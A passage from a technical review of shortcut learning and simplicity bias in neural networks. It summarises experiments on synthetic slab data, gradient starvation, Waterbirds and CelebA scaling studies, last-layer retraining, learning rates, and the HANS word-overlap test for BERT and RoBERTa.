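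The most direct counter-evidence comes from Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026). In *The Density of Thought*, they scored 3,204 Wikipedia sentences by the depth of their grammatical structure, which rises as clauses nest inside one another, and compared ten language models released between 2019 and 2023. They report that the models gave complex sentences more probability than simple ones, and that the gap grew with model size. In Pythia, a family of models with the same architecture and training data, the gap grew by 13% between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. It grew by 21% between the largest version of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which was released in 2023. They conclude that training methods matter more than size.

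Kalhan and colleagues also trained four small models, with 2 to 50 million parameters, on an artificial language of 67 words. When sentences of every depth were equally common in training, all four models assigned too much probability to the deeper ones. They were also 2.0 to 2.6 times more accurate, depending on the model, at learning a distribution that favoured deep sentences than one that favoured shallow ones.

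This contradicts the results on number sequences less directly than it seems to. A sentence with many nested clauses can be quite predictable, so grammatical depth is a poor stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Deeper sentences are also usually longer, which gives them an advantage if the scores are averaged per token, because later words have more context to help predict them. The sign of the gap is also in doubt. The paper defines its score so that higher values mean text is harder to predict, but it interprets a higher score for complex sentences as a higher probability. If that definition applies to this experiment, the complex sentences were harder to predict, not easier.

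The Pythia models would be good for repeating the expression-tree test, because anyone can download them and compute the probability they give to a fixed sequence. All sizes were trained on the same data, which removes one of the main objections to the GPT-3 comparison. Adding ambiguous beginnings such as 1, 2, 4 would help distinguish a stronger preference for simple rules from a better ability to recognise them.

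## Synthetic data: networks that use only the simplest of several features

Photographs, unlike the number sequences, contain shortcuts, but nobody knows every feature in them or how well each one predicts the label. Shah and colleagues made artificial data so they could control both.

### Lines and slabs

Each example in the synthetic data is a list of 50 numbers with a positive or negative label. One number is a linear feature, which lies between 0.1 and 1 in positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 in negative ones, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features, whose values fall into alternating bands of positive and negative examples. Separating five bands takes four cuts and separating seven takes six, so slabs are more complex under the measure that counts straight pieces. Each of the 50 numbers predicts the label perfectly on its own.

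The trained networks used only the linear feature, although a classifier that combined all 50 features would be the hardest to fool, because a small disturbance would have to change many of them at once. Shah and colleagues identified which features the networks used by shuffling features and measuring the AUC, a score that is 1.0 when a network ranks every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 when its ranking is no better than chance. When they shuffled the linear feature, the AUC fell to 0.5. When they shuffled all 49 slab features together, it stayed at 1.0 and the networks' confidence hardly changed. Yet after they removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. The result was the same when the simplest feature was a five-band slab and the others were seven-band slabs.

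In another version, the linear feature was less reliable than the slabs. It took a random value close to zero for 10% of the examples, so a single cut on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while the seven-band slabs remained perfect. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks and kept the best. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples, and about 50% once the linear feature was shuffled. They scored 98% to nearly 100% on the training data, so they had memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a slab.

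This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that simplicity bias minimises total description length. Of the 40,000 training examples, about 4,000 fall in the unreliable zone, and listing their labels takes roughly one bit each, or 4,000 bits in total. A slab rule needs six cuts and a direction in a 50-dimensional space, which probably takes a few hundred bits to describe. In the slab data at least, the networks therefore used the feature that was easiest to learn even though it gave a longer description of the data. Marty and colleagues later tested the compression account on coloured digits.

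### A digit above a photograph

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that join a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a 0 sits above a car, and in the other a 1 sits above a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images. Shuffling the digits reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.54, while shuffling the photographs left it at 1.00. The photographs alone would have been enough for good accuracy, since one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% with them. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result.

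Shah and colleagues found that the effect persisted across fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, three optimizers (the procedures that update the weights) and four activation functions. It also persisted when they penalized large weights, used dropout, which switches off random units during training, or scaled the initial weights from a tenth to ten times their normal size. Combining several networks did not help when all of them relied on the same linear feature. They trained on 40,000 or 50,000 examples, enough for a network to learn the slabs, and did not test whether more examples would change which feature it used.

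These experiments also varied size too little to support a claim about scale. The fully connected networks in most tests had one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, or roughly 5,000 to 100,000 parameters. One set had a single layer of 2,000 units, about half a million parameters, and still relied only on the linear feature and ignored the 249 slabs. The four image networks are larger but differ in design as well as size. The experiments could not have shown the bias strengthening with size, because a network that already ignores every complex feature cannot rely on the simple one any more strongly. They could have shown it weakening, but it did not weaken over this narrow range.

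A proof in the same paper extends the result to wider networks. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with d input coordinates, one of which is a linear feature and one a three-band slab. Gradient descent makes the weights on the linear feature about √d times as large as those on the slab. The result holds for widths up to nearly d², so it covers networks with far more parameters than inputs. But it describes the network after a fixed number of training steps and does not cover long training.

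With synthetic data of this kind, researchers can prove that networks can rely on shortcuts even when they have enough capacity and training examples. Researchers cannot use it to measure how often a large model meets a feature that is both trivial to extract and almost always right. A model pretrained on web text or photographs has to make many different predictions, and no single feature is enough for all of them.

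### Gradient starvation

One explanation for the slab results, gradient starvation, concerns the gradient that each example contributes during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the right label little probability. With two classes, the loss for one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the network's score in favour of the right label. Training on that example pushes m upward with a strength of 1/(1 + eᵐ).

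In the 1,900 photographs where both background and outline fit the label, m starts near zero, so each photograph pushes with a strength of about 0.5, which strengthens both features. The background is easier to learn and soon accounts for most of the score. Once the background alone has raised m to 5, the push has fallen to about 0.007, so the outline, which has barely begun to contribute, improves very slowly from then on.

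Examples that the simple rule gets wrong counteract this. If a network relies on the background to recognize cows, a photograph of a cow on sand keeps producing a gradient close to full strength. That gradient can teach the network the cow's outline or just help it memorize that photograph. In the slab data with the unreliable linear feature, the network evidently memorized the exceptions.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated gradient starvation with points on a plane and a two-layer network of 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, another optimizer, dropout and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

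Their theorem states that when two features occur in some of the same examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, so adding width alone cannot eliminate this effect in the setting it covers. However, a network's internal features hardly change during training in that setting, whereas large pretrained models develop new ones, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

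The proposed remedy replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps outputs small so that every example continues to influence training. On a set of celebrity portraits where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, this raised accuracy on the worst group, blond men, from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. In a test with coloured digits, the network trained this way still learned the colour shortcut, but it was less confident about colour, and the digit's shape could outweigh it. Pezeshki and colleagues note that in the digit test they chose the strength of the penalty using the test conditions, which is rarely possible in practice.

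Gradient starvation is harmless, and probably useful, when the dominant feature also holds in new data, because the network is then less likely to fit noise. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* described the drawback that networks fail to learn informative but rare features. These features make up much of the long tail of the data.

### Predictive features and available features

The "strength" of a feature in this theory combines how reliably it indicates the label with how easily a network can pick it up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, calling them predictivity and availability. They generated a shortcut and a core feature for each example, chose how often each feature agreed with the label, and spread both across the network's 100 inputs. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal,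 which is comparable to letting grass fill more of a photograph.

Shortcut bias is a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, on a scale from −1 to 1. The best classifier is the baseline because some reliance on a shortcut is sensible if it carries information. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough advantage in availability, they preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. An image network behaved similarly when the features were the colours of a circle and a square. It favoured the circle's colour if the circle covered more of the picture, even when that colour was less predictive.

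Nonlinear activation functions appear to cause the bias. Networks with linear units had little bias, while a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce one. The accompanying theory covers very wide two-layer networks and uses an approximation of the ReLU. In this theory, a linear network is exactly neutral, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Here a multiplies the feature's signal, and μ rises with the feature's predictivity, from about 1.04 for a feature that is right 85% of the time to about 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. With these two features, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the less predictive one once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth-order term, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but not a useful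 estimate of its size.

Predictivity and availability are harder to separate when measuring them than when generating the data. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability increases as its correlation with the label increases. The measure can also miss a shortcut that a network learns later than another.

### Depth and width have different effects

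Hermann and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of network size on this kind of data. They trained ReLU networks of various widths and depths on a fixed dataset, in which the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the signal of the core feature. Shortcut bias increased with depth, but they report no corresponding trend for width.

The low-rank experiments may explain why depth mattered here but made little difference to the fine detail of random ReLU networks. A low-rank function keeps few directions, and a feature with 64 times the signal is probably one of them. If this explanation is right, depth strengthens the preference for a dominant feature without making the function smoother. However, the networks were small and trained on only 3,200 examples.

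*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) reported that more width reduced a related effect, in which training on easy and hard examples together widens the accuracy gap between them. The data had no deliberate shortcut and equal numbers of easy and hard examples. For instance, Bell and Sagun combined an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a hard one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, into a single two-way classification. They divided the accuracy gap between the two groups after joint training by the gap after training on each group separately. A joint gap of 12 points and a separate gap of 10 give a ratio of 1.2, which means that joint training favoured the easy group.

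The factor averaged 1.19 for ResNet-18, a common image network, and fell almost to 1 as Bell and Sagun widened the network. It was highest early in training, so stopping early made the disparity worse. The drop with width is evidence that a wider network loses less accuracy on hard examples when easy ones are present. It does not show that a wider network relies less on shortcuts, because no feature in these tasks was designed to mislead.

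### Pretraining on a two-feature problem

Pretraining could change the outcome by making the core feature easy to use before the network is trained on labels. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) studied this for masked language modelling, in which a model learns to predict hidden words from the words around them.

His artificial problem has a shortcut with two possible values and a core feature that is one of up to 500 symbols. Even-numbered symbols belong to one class and odd-numbered ones to the other. The shortcut is like a single suggestive word, and the symbol is like the context around it. In the version with the strongest shortcut, the shortcut matches the label in 96% of examples, and all the mismatches occur among a middle group of symbols. The shortcut appears in every example, but any particular symbol appears in only one in 500, so a network tends to get stuck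 at 96% accuracy.

Suppose a model has learned in pretraining to predict the shortcut from the context, with the shortcut itself hidden. Chiang proves that a perfect prediction of this kind carries at least as much information about the label as the shortcut does, and that a simple linear classifier can learn from it at least as fast in the long run. In the artificial problem, the prediction matches the label for most symbols and is fifty-fifty for the middle group, where the shortcut is unreliable. The shortcut alone does not indicate where it is unreliable. Because the prediction comes entirely from the context, a network that uses it is using the core feature. The proof assumes that the context determines the label, and it does not guarantee that a trained network will use the prediction instead of the shortcut.

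To test that, Chiang pretrained the first layer of small linear networks to predict the shortcut from the symbol. He then trained the whole network on the labels, giving it the shortcut at the same initial scale as the prediction. The table gives the average number of steps to reach 100% accuracy with 500 symbols and the 96% shortcut.

| Layers | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
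| 1 | 11,127 | Not tested |
| 2 | 1,953 | 857 |
| 3 | 792 | 431 |

Without pretraining, the weight on the shortcut grew fastest at first, and the network reached 100% only after the weights on the middle symbols had overtaken it. With pretraining, the weight on the shortcut stopped growing after a few steps. Gradient starvation would explain this, because the pretrained layer already raises the score, leaving little gradient for the shortcut.

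Adding layers also shortened training, although it doesn't let a linear network represent anything new. All the networks had the same learning rate, and stacked layers can change their combined weights faster at a given rate, so the speedup may not be a benefit of size itself.

Shah and colleagues tried something similar with less success. They took a network that already relied on slabs and trained it on data that also had a linear feature. The network began to use the linear feature too, and relied considerably less on the slabs. When they mixed the starting weights half and half with random ones, the trained network used only the linear feature. Learning the slabs first helped, but later training could largely undo the benefit.

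Chiang also tested the idea on hate-speech detection, where words such as "gay" and "woman" are a shortcut because they often appear in hateful posts. Without pretraining, the model wrongly flagged 46% of harmless texts containing such words. Pretraining with ordinary random masking lowered this to 25%. When he never masked the identity words, so that the model did not learn to predict them from context, the rate was 32.5%. When he instead left the same number of random words unmasked, it was 25.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from something other than the mechanism in the proof. He pretrained on the task's own training texts, so the improvement did not come from a larger model or more text.

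## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds: more parameters on fixed data

The experiments on synthetic data mostly used networks of similar size. Researchers have varied size more systematically on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with a deliberate shortcut, and reached conflicting conclusions about whether larger networks do worse on the photographs where the shortcut fails.

Waterbirds comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto an ocean, a lake or a forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have a matching background. The 4,795 training photographs fall into four groups:

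| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives these sizes but swaps the two bird types. In the test set, each type appears equally often on land and water, so that there are enough photographs to measure accuracy in the rare groups.

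Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, was fine-tuned this way and classified every training photograph correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, the same kind of network had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

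### Reweighting stops working in large models

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) varied the size of models trained with reweighting. This method multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so all four groups count equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Reweighting requires knowing the group of every training example.

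The CelebA experiment used a small image network at widths from 1 to 96 times the narrowest. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Once the networks were wide enough to fit every training example, worst-group accuracy fell below 40%, although average accuracy improved.

In the Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained only a linear classifier. They passed each photograph through a pretrained ResNet-18 with fixed weights, combined the outputs at random into new features, and trained the classifier on those features. They varied the model's size by using between 1 and 10,000 random features. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 features, but at most 57.6% for models large enough to fit the whole training set.

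Under ordinary training, models of every size had low worst-group accuracy, about 56% on Waterbirds and below 50% on CelebA. Adding parameters therefore hurt accuracy mainly by removing the benefit of reweighting.

The benefit disappears because reweighting only matters when a model can't get every training example right. With reweighting, a small model that misclassifies some training photographs will get a few common ones wrong so that it can get the rare ones right, but a model that fits every photograph has no errors to shift. For linear classifiers, this argument can be made exact. If some classifier fits all the examples, long training leads to the same solution with or without reweighting.

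### Memorizing the fewest examples

A large model could fit the training set by using the bird's shape and memorizing the few photographs where the shape is unclear. Sagawa and colleagues created 3,000 artificial examples to study why it would use the background instead. Each example had 100 noisy copies of a shortcut and 100 much noisier copies of a core feature. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of the examples.

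Averaging the 100 copies of the core feature still gives the wrong label for about 16% of the examples, so a classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorize about 480 of them. A classifier that uses the shortcut can recover it almost perfectly, so it has to memorize only the 300 examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesize that large models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorization, which here is the shortcut.

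The results fit this account. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 45%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise, a large model did best.

They found that increasing model size reduced worst-group accuracy only when two conditions were both met. First, the groups had to be sufficiently unequal in size. When they were equal, relying on the shortcut would have left 1,500 exceptions, and large models did better than every small one. Second, the shortcut had to be at least as clear a signal as the core feature. Making the shortcut clearer hurt large models but had little effect on small ones, which could not memorize the exceptions and so had to use the core feature.

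Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Each example has one core feature, one shortcut feature and many random noise features. With enough noise features, every example has a nearly unique noise pattern, so the classifier can memorize an example by putting weight on its pattern, with almost no effect on any other prediction. Among the classifiers that fit all the examples with a fixed safety margin, training selects the one with the smallest weights. Memorizing an example makes the weights larger, which gives two bounds on their squared size:

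- using only the shortcut: at most γ₁² + γ₂ × (number of exceptions) / σ²
- using only the core feature: at least γ₃ × (number of examples) / σ²

Here σ² is the strength of the noise features and the γ's are constants. If exceptions are rare enough, relying on the shortcut gives smaller weights. The theorem shows that the worst-group error is then at least two thirds, compared with less than a quarter for a reweighted classifier without noise features. But it assumes an almost noiseless shortcut and at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, whereas Waterbirds has one in 20. So it proves that the effect can occur but doesn't predict its size for the bird photographs.

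In this explanation, a larger model has room to store the exceptions, but its preference for the solution with the fewest exceptions does not have to be stronger. The number of exceptions cannot be the only factor, though, because the networks that Shah and colleagues trained on slabs memorized thousands of examples instead of learning a reliable but more complex feature. Sagawa and colleagues made the core feature and the shortcut equally easy to learn in their artificial data, but they note that in real data a complicated core feature could also lead large models to the shortcut.

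If memorization is the problem, deleting examples from the common groups should help, because a classifier that uses the core feature then has fewer examples to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 224 Waterbirds photographs, less than 5% of the data. Larger models trained on the subsampled data had better average and worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a large model trained this way reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the best small model trained with reweighting on all the data. A strong penalty on large weights also helped large reweighted models. With that penalty, increasing model size improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but still reduced it on CelebA.

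### Larger pretrained networks do better

Reweighting and subsampling require group labels, which are often unavailable. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore studied ordinary training and ran it until every network fitted the training data almost perfectly. They used three families of image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and the language model BERT. They varied depth and width separately, and started from random or pretrained weights.

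Their tasks were Waterbirds, two versions of CelebA, and MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" and "nothing" are a shortcut because they appear more often in contradictions.

In networks trained from random weights, size had almost no effect on worst-group accuracy. Among pretrained networks, larger models consistently did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and about equally well on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a 152-layer ResNet was about 18% lower than that of an 18-layer one, though Pham and colleagues do not say whether they mean percentage points.

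These results are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size made little difference to worst-group accuracy under ordinary training. Pham and colleagues add the finding that pretrained networks improve with size. In their experiments, pretraining affects every layer and fine-tuning adjusts all of them, so a larger network can start with better features. In the Waterbirds experiment with random features, every model received the same information from one fixed ResNet-18, and extra parameters only made memorizing easier.

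Since worst-group accuracy is only indirect evidence of shortcut reliance, the larger networks may simply have recognised birds better in general.

### Class balance changes the trend

The Waterbirds dataset has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so some of the errors on waterbirds may come from the difference in class size rather than the backgrounds. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, corrected for this with class balancing, which needs only the class labels. They compared subsetting, which deletes examples from the larger class; upsampling, which draws examples from the smaller class more often; and upweighting, which makes the smaller class count more in the loss.

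They fine-tuned pretrained ConvNeXt-V2 image networks and BERT models ranging from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, without early stopping. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gains were up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted the whole training set and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models had the same or lower worst-group accuracy. The largest drops occurred on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, where the shortcut is the mention of groups such as Christians or women.

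The right way to balance the classes depends on which groups are rare. In CelebA the rare group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so deleting pictures of people with other hair colours increases blond men's share of the data. In Waterbirds, deleting landbirds until the classes are equal would also cut the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues got the best result on Waterbirds, 81.1%, by deleting landbirds until the ratio was 2:1 and then upsampling the waterbirds.

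Upsampling and upweighting alone failed much as reweighting did in the earlier results. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the models overfitted to the rare group in the smaller class because its examples appeared so often or were weighted so heavily.

They also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with class balancing. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy improved more clearly with size than it had without balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend, although ConvNeXt-V2 networks did improve with size.

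| Study | Training | Starting point | Worst-group accuracy as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Reweighted groups | Fixed pretrained features (Waterbirds), new network (CelebA) | Falls once the model fits everything |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Equal groups by deletion | Same | Rises |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary | Same | Poor at every size |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary | Random weights | Almost no change |
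| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary | Pretrained | Rises on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Suitable class balancing | Pretrained | Generally rises |
| LaBonte and colleagues | No balancing or an unsuitable method | Pretrained | Flat or falls |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in training and starting point. Adding parameters lowers worst-group accuracy when training gives extra weight to a few rare examples and the model becomes large enough to memorize them. It tends to raise worst-group accuracy when the larger model also has better pretrained features, or when training leaves out enough common examples.

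Class imbalance cannot explain the decline that Sagawa and colleagues found. LaBonte and colleagues describe that experiment as ordinary training on unequal classes, but the decline appeared when all four groups had equal weight, which also gives the two classes equal weight. The cleanest test would be to vary the size of pretrained networks while fine-tuning all their layers with group reweighting. The main experiments in these three studies do not include this test.

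Early stopping further complicates the comparison because it can help or hurt depending on the training method. In the original Waterbirds experiments, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7% after one pass through the data under ordinary training, probably because it had learned little beyond the background and the more common class. Group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, reached 86.0% after one pass but only 76.9% when training continued until the network fitted all the training data. LaBonte and colleagues likewise found that well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. All three comparisons of size trained their large models to near-perfect accuracy or as close as they could get, so they mostly measure the setting where memorization matters most.

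### Retraining only the last layer

Poor worst-group accuracy could mean that a network never learned what distinguishes the birds, or that it learned this but gave the background too much influence. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how consistently the background matched the bird. They tested each resulting network on ordinary test photographs and on the same birds against plain grey.

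| Share of matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, test photographs | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network fine-tuned without any mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did once the misleading backgrounds were removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a photograph was approximately the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. For example, if a lake adds 3 points towards "waterbird" and a sparrow's shape adds 2 towards "landbird", the network classifies the photograph as "waterbird", although it has correctly identified the shape.

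If the network has already learned the core feature, changing how much each feature counts should be enough. Deep feature reweighting keeps the earlier layers unchanged, discards the last layer, and trains a new one on a small set of photographs with equal numbers from each group. It raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above the 91.4% of group DRO, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Gains on language tasks were smaller, such as from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI.

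Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted to match the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. This drop is expected, because the background helps when it matches the bird in most test photographs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this kind of trade-off in a mathematical model of ordinary training, which implies that using a shortcut can improve performance on data like the training data.

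ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so the networks had probably learned to recognise them before fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new linear classifier using the network's internal features could recognise the harder image almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. When the digit always matched the label, the classifier did well if the lower image was simple, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

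These results qualify the finding that networks ignore complex features. A network can rely entirely on a shortcut while still representing the core feature, and a few training examples that are exceptions to the shortcut seem to help it learn that feature. The results also suggest that a network's reliance on a shortcut can change a lot while what it has learned changes little. A larger pretrained network could do better simply because its bird-shape features are stronger relative to its background features.

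However, retraining the last layer only partly corrects the tendency of ImageNet networks to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 went by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### Learning rate

Two studies used ordinary training to fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and got worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 74.9% on Waterbirds. That gap is nearly as large as the gap Pham and colleagues found between their smallest and largest ResNets, if their figure is in percentage points. Training settings can evidently matter about as much as size.

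One of these settings is the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each training step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues reported in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) that higher learning rates consistently reduced shortcut reliance, up to the rate at which training became unstable. They tested networks ranging from small fully connected ones to a Wide ResNet with 101 layers, on pictures where colour, image corruption or a brighter digit served as the shortcut. The shortcut was wrong in 2.5% or 10% of the training examples, depending on the dataset. They also fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer, an image network built on the attention layers used in language models, on CelebA and Waterbirds and found similar results. Their main plots rescale each curve, so they show the direction of the effect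 more clearly than its size.

Their explanation builds on the same loss function as gradient starvation. Early in training, a network follows the shortcut, so it gets the common examples right and the exceptions wrong. A high learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in both its right and wrong answers. If it gives a common example a score of 5 in favour of the right label and an exception a score of −5, the exception's loss is about 750 times as large. If both scores double, the ratio rises to about 220,000. The exceptions come to dominate the loss, as if they had been given more weight, and training pushes the network away from the shortcut. With a low learning rate, this pressure is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut and gradually memorize the exceptions.

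In support of this, Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy on test data without the shortcut correlation was higher when the share of the loss from exceptions reached a higher peak during training. However, they acknowledge that this is far from a complete explanation.

Learning rate also complicates the comparisons of size. Pham and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for ResNets with random weights and 0.0005 for pretrained ones of varying depth, so the two groups differed in more than pretraining. Within each series, they used the same learning rate for all sizes, but the best rate for a small network may not be the best for a large one. Tuning it separately for each size would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra parameters. The range of sizes is also limited. The largest version of GPT-3 has about 1,700 times as many parameters as the largest network that LaBonte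 and colleagues tested.

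## Grammar and word overlap: more pretraining text in the same architecture

In the bird experiments, researchers mostly varied the number of parameters and kept the data fixed. Language researchers have also done the reverse, pretraining one architecture on different amounts of text and testing which rules it picks up in fine-tuning. The shortcut they have studied most is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set for it, called HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

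### The word-overlap shortcut

HANS is meant for models fine-tuned on the 393,000 sentence pairs of MultiNLI, a sentence-inference task also used as a worst-group benchmark. When every word of the second sentence in a MultiNLI pair also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first, or is "entailed" by it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence has a negation and the second does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with another surface rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

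HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Half follow the overlap rule and half break it. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although both premises contain the same words.

After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT reached 84% on that dataset's own test pairs. On HANS it was right on at least 95% of the pairs that follow the rule. The pairs that break it come in three kinds, and guessing would give 50% on each:

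| Kind of pair | Example of a false entailment | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch of the first sentence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 4% |
| A complete clause of the first sentence | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 16% |

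Three models without BERT's pretraining scored between 1% and 11% on these pairs. People recruited online got 77% of the rule-breaking pairs and 75% of the others right, so the sentences are somewhat hard for people but do not bias them toward one answer.

BERT does well on other tests that require telling a verb's subject from its object. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training data more than a lack of grammatical knowledge. When they added 30,000 pairs of the HANS type to MultiNLI, BERT got every part of HANS right. It did not always generalize to sentence types left out of the added pairs, with an accuracy of 98% on one such type and 0% on passives.

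### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

Later models did better on HANS without any added pairs. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text (160 GB instead of 16 GB). The paper's scores are averages over all of HANS, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

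BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, scored 49.9% when trained from random weights and 62.5% when pretrained. RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 74.1%. BERT-large, which has three times the parameters of BERT-base and the same pretraining text, scored 71.4%. Ten times the text therefore helped slightly more than three times the parameters. RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure, so the extra text may not explain all of the improvement.

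Tu and colleagues found that pretraining helps models generalize from a few training examples that break the overlap rule, but does not replace those examples. By their count, MultiNLI contains 727 such pairs, though McCoy and colleagues may have matched words more strictly. Tu and colleagues ranked all the non-entailed pairs by word overlap and deleted those with the most overlap first. HANS accuracy fell in every model, while deleting equally many random pairs did no harm. After a 6.4% cut, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance and no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large, which had the most parameters and pretraining text, did slightly better.

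Learning from the exceptions also takes time. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the exceptions took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Gradient starvation would predict this, since exceptions keep producing strong gradients after the common examples have stopped. The image networks in the Waterbirds experiments often just memorized their exceptions at this stage. BERT evidently learned something general from them, and Tu and colleagues leave open why.

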